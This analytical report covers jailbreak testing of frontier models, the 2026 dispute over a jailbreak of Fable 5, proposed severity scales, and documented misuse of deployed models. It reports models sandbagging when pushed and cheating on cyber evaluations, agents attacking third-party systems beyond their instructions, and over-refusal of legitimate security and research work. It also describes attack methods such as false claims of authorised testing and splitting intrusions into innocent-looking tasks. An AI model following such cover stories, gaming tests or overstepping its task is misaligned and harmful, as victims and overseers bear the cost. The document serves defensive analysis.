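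The version that testers attack may also differ from the one that customers use. Outside testers worked on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, and Anthropic argues that the model's safeguards behave much the same from one snapshot to the next. This argument is more convincing for the separate classifier, which the company can keep unchanged, than for refusals, which further training can alter. AISI says that it sometimes tests models before release or with safeguards that differ from the public version's. The older models in a comparison can change too, and OpenAI notes that its scores for them may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched.

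AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent rate of progress. In one of AISI's cyber tests, better software around the model let it reach a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens it had needed before. If testers set the computing budget too low, a model may fail an offensive task only because it ran out of computation, and testers may mistake the failure for evidence that the safeguards worked. A low budget could also distort the estimated lag between open and closed models if extra computation helps closed models more.

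Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that does so may refuse more often than it would in ordinary use, which makes it look stricter than it is, or deliberately do badly on a capability test (sandbagging), which makes it look less dangerous. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for spontaneous sandbagging and found none, although in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The search relied on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and newer models may reveal less there. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to do so. OpenAI had to provoke this behaviour, so it isn't evidence that Astra's published scores are wrong, but it makes a test that finds no sandbagging harder to rely on.

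Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds a shortcut to the answer gets credit for an attack it may not be able to carry out, unless someone checks how it succeeded.

OpenAI is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which could at least settle what counts as one. A fair comparison would also need the same team to attack each model with the same tasks, access and budget. AISI comes closest to being able to do this, since it tests models from several developers. But its trends report doesn't name them, so customers can't tell which product's safeguards lasted seven hours rather than 10 minutes.

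## Public demonstrations and the dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models after a report that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. Officials treated the report as a matter of national security, while Anthropic and many security professionals thought it described routine defensive work. No agreed standard existed for judging how serious such a finding was, and several groups have since tried to create one.

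### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to a source close to the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

Shortly after the launch, a red-teamer known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with the model's alleged system prompt. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, and that overcoming refusals does not disable the separate classifiers. The company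 also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

The distinction between refusals and classifiers matters a great deal for hacking, where classifiers provide most of the protection. It is less reassuring for psychological manipulation, where the model's own refusals were the main barrier. Fallback might explain the answers that came from another model, in which case those screenshots would show the classifiers working. SecurityWeek's article doesn't establish whether this happened.

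A second challenge came privately. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were meant to block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its warning put its own interests at risk. It said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

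Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 pm the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 pm.

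### What Amazon's researchers did

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the controls. Her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* is the most detailed public description. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 declined a request for a security review but carried out what amounted to ordinary code repair. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

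Moussouris concluded that the model had done what defenders need it to do every day. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because a model that refused such requests would be worse at repairing software.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could still use the technique to find flaws to exploit, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*. A script that tests a repair can also resemble an exploit, since it may have to attack the old version to show that the new one is safe. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

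Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws that Amazon had reported. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. This is the best public evidence on how serious the finding was, and it strongly suggests that the researchers' output gave an attacker nothing new.

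However, reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, especially if the tester already knows which file contains the flaw. Anthropic didn't publish how many attempts or hints the weaker models had. The same technique might also have found flaws in other software that weaker models would miss. In the company's own tests with safeguards off, Mythos 5 found flaws in 80 percent of open-source targets and Opus 4.8 in 38.5 percent. If code repair gave users the full ability of the model underneath Fable 5, at least 41 percent of such targets would contain a flaw that it found and Opus 4.8 missed. Anthropic said the technique exposed no unique abilities, but testing weaker models on the flaws already in the report can't establish that.

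### The open letter

By Monday 15 June, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it, and the signers included people at Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos. They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly. They also said Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

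Moussouris acknowledged that most of the signers had not read Amazon's report. They were therefore judging it second-hand, though they could speak from experience about what other models do in security work.

The letter also went further than Anthropic did, stating that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws (quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5 did this more effectively than any other model, and that Fable 5 was safe because its safeguards withheld that ability. Amazon's examples were minor on either account, but a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would matter little if the letter was right and could matter a lot if Anthropic was. Anthropic's exploit tests support its own account, at least for the hardest work.

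### The government's case and its critics

The government's reasoning is known mainly from officials' remarks and unnamed sources. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access.

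There is a reasonable argument for a short pause. Officials had a credible report about a days-old model whose maker described its underlying abilities as exceptionally dangerous. They couldn't know within a day whether the technique would work on harder tasks, and a pause would have given them time to find out. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If true, that would have made the matter more urgent, but it was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion with the company.

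In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases of leading models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who thinks some export restrictions on AI may be warranted, made a similar criticism of the process.

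The complaint about standards has some merit. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. By the usual definition, that was a much more serious finding than a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had set. That position is coherent, but it makes the underlying model's capability matter far more than the jailbreak's severity.

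The controls were also poorly suited to the stated problem. Barring foreign nationals doesn't repair a safeguard, and Americans can misuse a model too. The controls also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had looser safeguards and so didn't need Amazon's technique.

### The return of Fable 5

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a team to monitor its reporting channels 24 hours a day.

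The speed of the repair makes Anthropic's refusal to act in June harder to defend. It doesn't disprove Moussouris's claim that the behaviour couldn't be fixed without harming defenders, because Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she took this as confirmation. Anthropic didn't publish how many more harmless requests the classifier blocked, so nobody outside the company can say how much it disrupted legitimate work.

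Within about two months, Anthropic relaxed this part of its policy and let the public use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the main thing Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Opus 5 finds such flaws about as often as Mythos 5. The change suggests that Anthropic came to see blocking this work as more harmful than allowing it, though it doesn't prove that the June concern was unreasonable at the time.

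### What a demonstration can show

The published claims against Fable 5 were demonstrations that the model had done something it was supposed to refuse. An adversarial test can include successes like these, but its results are easier to interpret if the testers record how they got them.

| | Public demonstration | Well-documented adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of cases | The demonstrator chooses what to show | Testers choose the tasks before they see the results |
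| Failed attempts | Usually unknown | Testers count them |
| Baseline | Often missing | Testers try the same tasks on weaker models, or without safeguards |
| Stated threat | Often any answer that looks forbidden | A harmful task that an attacker would need to complete |
| Repeatability | Others need the method and the same version of the model | Testers record both and repeat the attempts |
| Incentives | Attention, reputation or commercial advantage | Payment or access, often from the developer |

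Real cases fall between these columns. Amazon's researchers compared three models and planted some of the flaws themselves, so they already knew those answers. According to Moussouris, their method also involved several manual steps, so a fair assessment would have to separate the model's contribution from the researchers'. Many of the tests before Fable 5's release also fell short of the right-hand column, including ALICE, which did not publish its hours.

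Failed attempts deserve the most attention. Suppose that a weak set of safeguards fails once in 100 attempts and a strong set once in 10,000. If the public makes 100,000 independent attempts on each, the chance of at least one success is practically 100 percent for the weak set. For the strong set it is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

An observer who knows only that somebody succeeded therefore can't tell the two sets apart, although one fails a hundred times as often as the other. If each set had faced only 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 percent for the weaker set and 1 percent for the stronger, so a success would be strong evidence of weakness. SecurityWeek's account of Pliny's claim doesn't include the number of attempts.

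When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and few specialists would disagree. A single jailbreak would refute a claim that nobody can get past the model's safeguards, but Anthropic had not made that claim. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If everyone already expects some jailbreaks to exist, they learn little from another example unless it shows how much harm the jailbreak allows or how easily someone can find it.

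Anthropic claimed, more specifically, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Refuting that would require applying one method to many harmful tasks and showing that the answers were useful. Screenshots on four subjects suggest that a method may work broadly, but they don't establish that one method produced them all or that the answers would help an attacker.

In July, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The tests were designed to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, though this does not show that they would withstand other attacks. The result still gives buyers and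 officials a baseline that neither Pliny's screenshots nor the public accounts of Amazon's report could provide, and it suggests that Fable 5 was among the better-protected models shortly after its return.

### When developers show refusals

A developer can be just as selective with its examples. A screenshot of a model declining to write ransomware shows only that the model declined one wording of the request once. Another user might get the ransomware by rephrasing the request, or the model might refuse legitimate requests from a hospital's security team just as firmly.

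Anthropic's answer to Pliny included a stronger kind of evidence, a wider review of recent usage that found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce dangerous content. A review of real traffic doesn't rely on hand-picked cases, but it could have missed some misuse, because a request disguised well enough to get past the classifiers might also have got past the review. To judge the finding, readers would need to know how many conversations the company examined and how often the same review caught test attacks planted in the traffic.

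The figure of over 99 percent for the new classifier is a rate, which is better evidence than an example, but it applies to only one technique, which Anthropic already had. The company had a strong commercial reason to announce a high number that day. That doesn't make the number wrong, but Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts or the range of variants.

Developers could do much more than demonstrators to solve these problems, because they hold the records of failed attempts. After someone publicly claims a jailbreak, the company could report how many prompts that person sent, how many the classifiers blocked and which model answered each one. It would have to respect the user's privacy, but someone who has announced a jailbreak might well agree to the disclosure.

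Demonstrations of over-refusal need the same caution. Resilient Cyber describes how a request to Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks was passed to Opus 4.8. This is a clear example of a mistaken block, but it doesn't show how many researchers had the same experience.

### How the severity scale works

After the dispute, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early version in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

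Its four axes are capability gain, breadth (how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on), ease of weaponisation (how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack) and discoverability (how easily an attacker could obtain the technique).

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on how much the output would help an experienced hacker, and it is lower if they have to sort good answers from bad ones. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. One jailbreak could produce expert-level exploits but take a specialist days to operate, while another could work for anyone at the first attempt but produce only textbook material.

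If capability gain is zero, reviewers stop and rate the finding CJS-0. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it because of an especially severe output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or because the jailbreak is materially worse when combined with others.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor *b*. With scores *g*, *s*, *w* and *d* on the four axes, the risk is then proportional to

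b^g × b^s × b^w × b^d = b^(g+s+w+d),

so the sum of the scores is a logarithmic measure of the risk. This also explains why the scale needs a separate rule for zero gain. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk however easy it is to find, and no finite score on a logarithmic scale can represent zero risk. A zero on breadth doesn't stop the calculation, because a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability can still do harm if the vulnerability is important enough.

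*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0 because any tutorial would supply it.

### Log4Shell before and after

In two of the three cases in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model is assumed to be able to find it. The capability gain is above zero, so reviewers also assess the other axes. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, but reviewers could still raise the final level because the flaw was new, critical and present in widely used software.

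In the third case, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, and the finding is CJS-0 because scanners already detect it.

Letting the rating fall as tools improve makes sense if the purpose is to decide how urgently to respond, but it means the scale doesn't measure the strength of a model's safeguards. A company could receive 50 reports, all rated CJS-0, because its safeguards limited attackers to trivial tasks or because people happened to test the reported jailbreaks on well-known flaws. In the second case, the same techniques might work just as well on flaws that nobody else can find.

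### Who sets the baseline

Amazon's report would be a good test of the scale. If reviewers measured only the flaws described in the report, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would suggest little or no gain, but measuring what the technique could have found in other software would require new experiments. The draft could support either approach, because it defines the gain by what "a single successful jailbreak" provides but also warns of the danger if a jailbreak let Fable 5 reliably find types of flaws that no other model could.

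The draft mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable publicly deployed resources for the baseline. It is less clear whether a competitor's model counts if it also needs a jailbreak, or if it finds the flaw once in 50 attempts. A generous baseline makes almost any jailbreak look minor, so the company whose model is under review has an interest in choosing one.

The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection because a company can give low scores in the first place. Capability gain is the obvious place to do so, since a single zero ends the assessment. The draft should at least require reviewers to name the tool that matches the jailbreak and describe how they tested it, so that others can check the comparison. It should also specify whether reviewers can raise a finding after a zero, because a jailbreak that is useless alone might be dangerous in combination with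 another, and the draft lists this as a reason for raising a level.

Measuring each jailbreak against the latest tools can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new generation of models lets attackers do 20 percent more than the last, and someone jailbreaks each generation soon after its release. Reviewers may rate every jailbreak as minor because it adds only 20 percent to what is already available, but after five generations attackers can do about 2.5 times as much (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49).

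Jailbreaks get the highest score for capability gain if they produce expert-level output or significantly speed up experts. That is reasonable for the most sophisticated intrusions. But there are far more novices than experts, and a technique that turned thousands of novices into competent thieves might cause more total harm than one that saved a few experts some time. The ease and discoverability axes account for some of this, but only after the capability gain axis has limited the score.

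### Lessons from software flaws

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS gave the security industry a useful common language but worked badly when organisations used its scores alone to decide what to fix first. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision process that considers more factors.

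The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on where the model is deployed. A jailbreak that is a nuisance on a customer-service chatbot is a serious danger on an agent that can change a company's live systems. The CJS scale doesn't account for what the model can access, so the same jailbreak would get the same level at two organisations with very different exposure.

It also has no axis for evidence of real attacks. Security teams can supplement CVSS with a separate estimate of how likely attackers are to use a flaw within the next 30 days. For jailbreaks, ease of weaponisation and discoverability are rough substitutes, but attackers may ignore an easy technique and already be using a difficult one. If the government's suspicion about a Chinese-linked group had been correct, that might have mattered more than any score on the four axes.

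CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but separate the questions differently.

| What reviewers assess | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak makes available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests for which it works | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works on single requests, conversations or long agentic tasks | No separate axis | Depth |
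| How easily others can use it | Ease of weaponisation | Diffusion |
| How easily others can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

A depth axis would have been useful for the tests of Fable 5, because AISI's jailbreak worked on single requests within hours but not reliably on long tasks. That difference is central to judging the danger, and the CJS scale can reflect it only indirectly, through its existing axes.

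CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to take over much of the assessment from the companies. The agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from different developers and then match the response to the risk, from a repair to identity checks to cutting off public access. Testing across developers would give reviewers a shared baseline, which they could have used in June to check Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls and would also help decide whether a jailbreak justified them.

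A reviewer's technical competence may not be enough to make an assessment acceptable to both sides. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her as a reviewer had not helped. Whatever her politics, it would have been fair to want a second reviewer, because Anthropic had chosen her and she vouched for its reading of Amazon's report.

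The newsletter Resilient Cyber would rather have an independent industry body be responsible for a jailbreak scale, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and has been developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, government agencies and other companies are also represented among the founding members.

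### Revisions since July

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's earlier draft. An industry-wide scale would make it harder for one company to adopt a convenient definition and would reduce the risk that every developer uses a different one. But it wouldn't answer Resilient Cyber's objection, because the companies whose models are under review would still own the scale.

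A scale is also of little use if researchers don't report what they find. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls it markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers whose models may have the same weakness. Reporting to other developers could help establish the baseline, because several companies would learn whether the technique works on their models. But the programme pays nothing, so a researcher who has spent weeks on a jailbreak may prefer a paid bounty or the publicity of announcing it online.

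## Misuse observed in deployed systems

People who use a jailbreak to commit a crime have no reason to report it, so most of what the public knows about this misuse comes from investigations that AI developers carry out on their own services and choose to publish. These reports describe attackers with their own aims and real victims, which no test before release can reproduce.

### Data extortion with a coding agent

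Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although the report elsewhere describes some demands as above $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

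A criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely claimed the criminal was an authorised security tester. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during live intrusions and disguised malware to evade antivirus software. It also made decisions that a criminal would normally make, such as which data to take and, after analysing a victim's finances, how much to demand.

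Anthropic does not mention any refusals in its account of the case. Its investigators found the operation by searching for suspicious activity, which the company calls ad hoc threat hunting, rather than through an automatic alarm. The company started building a classifier for this kind of attack only afterwards. The case is therefore good evidence that a fairly simple cover story could defeat both the trained refusals and the automatic checks of mid-2025.

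### An espionage campaign run largely by the model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

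The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, but together they made up an intrusion, a problem Glukhov and colleagues had described two years earlier. The operators also posed as employees of security firms and told the model it was taking part in defensive testing.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests, but didn't define the unit of work. The report does give times for two tasks. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was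 between about 1 and 14 percent, so the estimate is plausible for this kind of task. It is weak evidence of whose role mattered more, since people chose the targets and decided when to attack.

The model's mistakes also hindered the group. It overstated its findings, reported login details that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all of its output. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it is not a deliberate safeguard and will presumably shrink as models become more reliable.

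Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity. It then spent ten days establishing the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been active before it was detected.

### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the most common use of AI was for offensive tooling such as malware, found in 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560. These attackers mostly wanted working code, which defenders also want.

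The fullest recent account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of its cyber cases show the range:

| Attackers, as Anthropic describes them | Scale | The model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operators | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Ran phishing, took part in intrusions, rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it |
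| Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 customers of one software company, among other breaches | Did nearly all of the work in some thefts |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched security products for unknown flaws, with over a dozen possible finds in one month |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Helped write an exploit and build a search engine for stolen personal data |

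Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and CyberScoop led its coverage with that claim. The hacktivist's results suggest that one person can now do what used to take a team. But Anthropic's evidence about attackers in general comes only from those it caught. A very skilled group might be missing from the comparison because it avoided detection or used a model on its own computers. Anthropic also points out that more autonomy did not always mean more harm, because a human directed every step of several of the most serious breaches.

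The attackers used familiar methods, such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched systems, but they moved faster than before. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

### Influence campaigns and weapons

The September report gives some of the evidence on planning that refusal tests lack. It describes nine influence operations. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most drew little response from real readers. The operations with the widest audiences belonged to state media, which already had listeners and viewers, so it is evidently far easier to produce propaganda with a model than to find an audience for it.

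OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, likely from China, that the company banned. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a Russian and an Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre employed local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own work. The operators used ChatGPT for other parts of the campaign, including fake leaked documents.

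In the military cases, the users already had expertise and hardware. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Another user, whom Anthropic links to Iran, had the model compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public information.

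### Which requests the models refused

Refusals worked best when users were open about what they wanted. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller pieces across later sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests, so nine out of ten could be a rounded rate or a literal count.

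OpenAI reported that Russian-speaking criminals sought its models' help in developing tools to steal passwords and control other people's computers. The company said its models refused requests that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application" (quoted in IT Brew, 2025). Such refusals don't cover dual-use requests, which can make up most of the work of building such a tool.

After a refusal, users often reworded their requests and continued the project. When Claude identified a fabricated dossier on a Malaysian politician as material for defamation, the user negotiated milder wording and carried on. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude first refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, then complied after further prompting and named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. A related operation continued over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic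 acknowledged that its safeguards had not worked consistently.

The same user may also get help with one part of an operation and a refusal on another. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The headline applies only to that request. The user also asked the model to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI got much of its evidence about the operations from those requests.

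Some harm could not be detected from a single conversation. A company in China ran more than 4,700 Claude personas on dating apps that promised users real people, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and the model stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. Better refusals would have helped in the few exchanges where the model's reasoning identified the harm. Detecting the harm in the rest required someone to link the accounts to the business behind them.

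### Attackers who went elsewhere

None of the cyber cases in the September report involved Fable 5 or a Mythos model. That is consistent with strong safeguards, but Fable 5 was on sale for only just over two of the nine months covered. The report would also not include a successful jailbreak that nobody noticed.

One case is more direct evidence that safeguards can deter misuse. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems to train their own model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so the researchers gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

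This was a success for Anthropic, but the researchers continued their project with other models. In a biological case, a company that resold access to AI models automated this switch with software that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that attackers increasingly used several models.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

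Unlike in the cases above, no person wanted the harmful result in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when the agents compromised a third party's systems. They had instructions to develop exploits for the test, but no permission to attack anyone outside it.

OpenAI later built a simulated version of the test with tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. These figures measure whether a model stays within its task. They shouldn't be added to misuse statistics or read as refusal rates, because a model could reliably refuse criminals and still overstep an honest user's instructions. OpenAI uses separate monitors that can pause or stop an agent for such behaviour.

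### Monitoring, bans and stricter treatment

Anthropic and OpenAI now look for patterns across conversations, but attackers split their work between accounts, which makes the conversations hard to link. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and the Iranian malware developer spread the work over 16 organisations with free accounts.

Data retention gives investigators records to search. Anthropic says that its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 causes real difficulties with customers but lets it study and repair jailbreaks. A month of records would have covered only the last month of a nine-month campaign that the company described in 2025. The biological reseller chose a service that stored no data, which hid the content of its users' conversations. Those users could still reach Claude through such services after Anthropic banned the associated accounts.

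Astra applies stricter refusals only to accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, so most defenders don't face them. But this approach depends on the account's history reflecting the person using it, which it doesn't when an API key is stolen. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the malicious traffic with the real owners' traffic. An attacker using a respectable company's key may look like a low-risk customer, and cutting off the key also interrupts the company's own work.

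Outsiders sometimes notice what a developer has missed. A tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian influence, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Another tip, from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service, led Anthropic to a Kenyan campaign on Claude. Such exchanges matter when attackers use several models. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), an OpenAI investigator said that the company then gets "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one of them.

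### How quickly enforcement works

The published cases include many durations, but they measure different things.

| Case | Published time |
|---|---|
| North Korean malware group, October 2024 | Anthropic banned two of four new accounts before any prompt, and the group abandoned the others |
| Russian-speaking malware developer, 2025 | Samples appeared on a public scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code |
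| Chinese espionage campaign, September 2025 | Ten days of investigation after detection |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | About three weeks of attacks using one stolen key |
| Hacktivist, spring 2026 | One month on stolen keys |
| Chinese group targeting Vietnam, 2025 | Nine-month campaign |
| Biological reseller, May 2026 | Operator regained access within days of a ban |

Anthropic stopped the North Korean group early because the group used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. An attacker with fresh infrastructure would not have triggered that check.

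The September report doesn't give the usual time between an attacker's first harmful request and the ban, which is the figure most relevant to Anthropic's defence. OpenAI has a team available around the clock to respond to newly found jailbreaks, but that doesn't show how long a response takes. Even a ban within a day would come too late for victims of a three-hour intrusion, though it could protect later targets.

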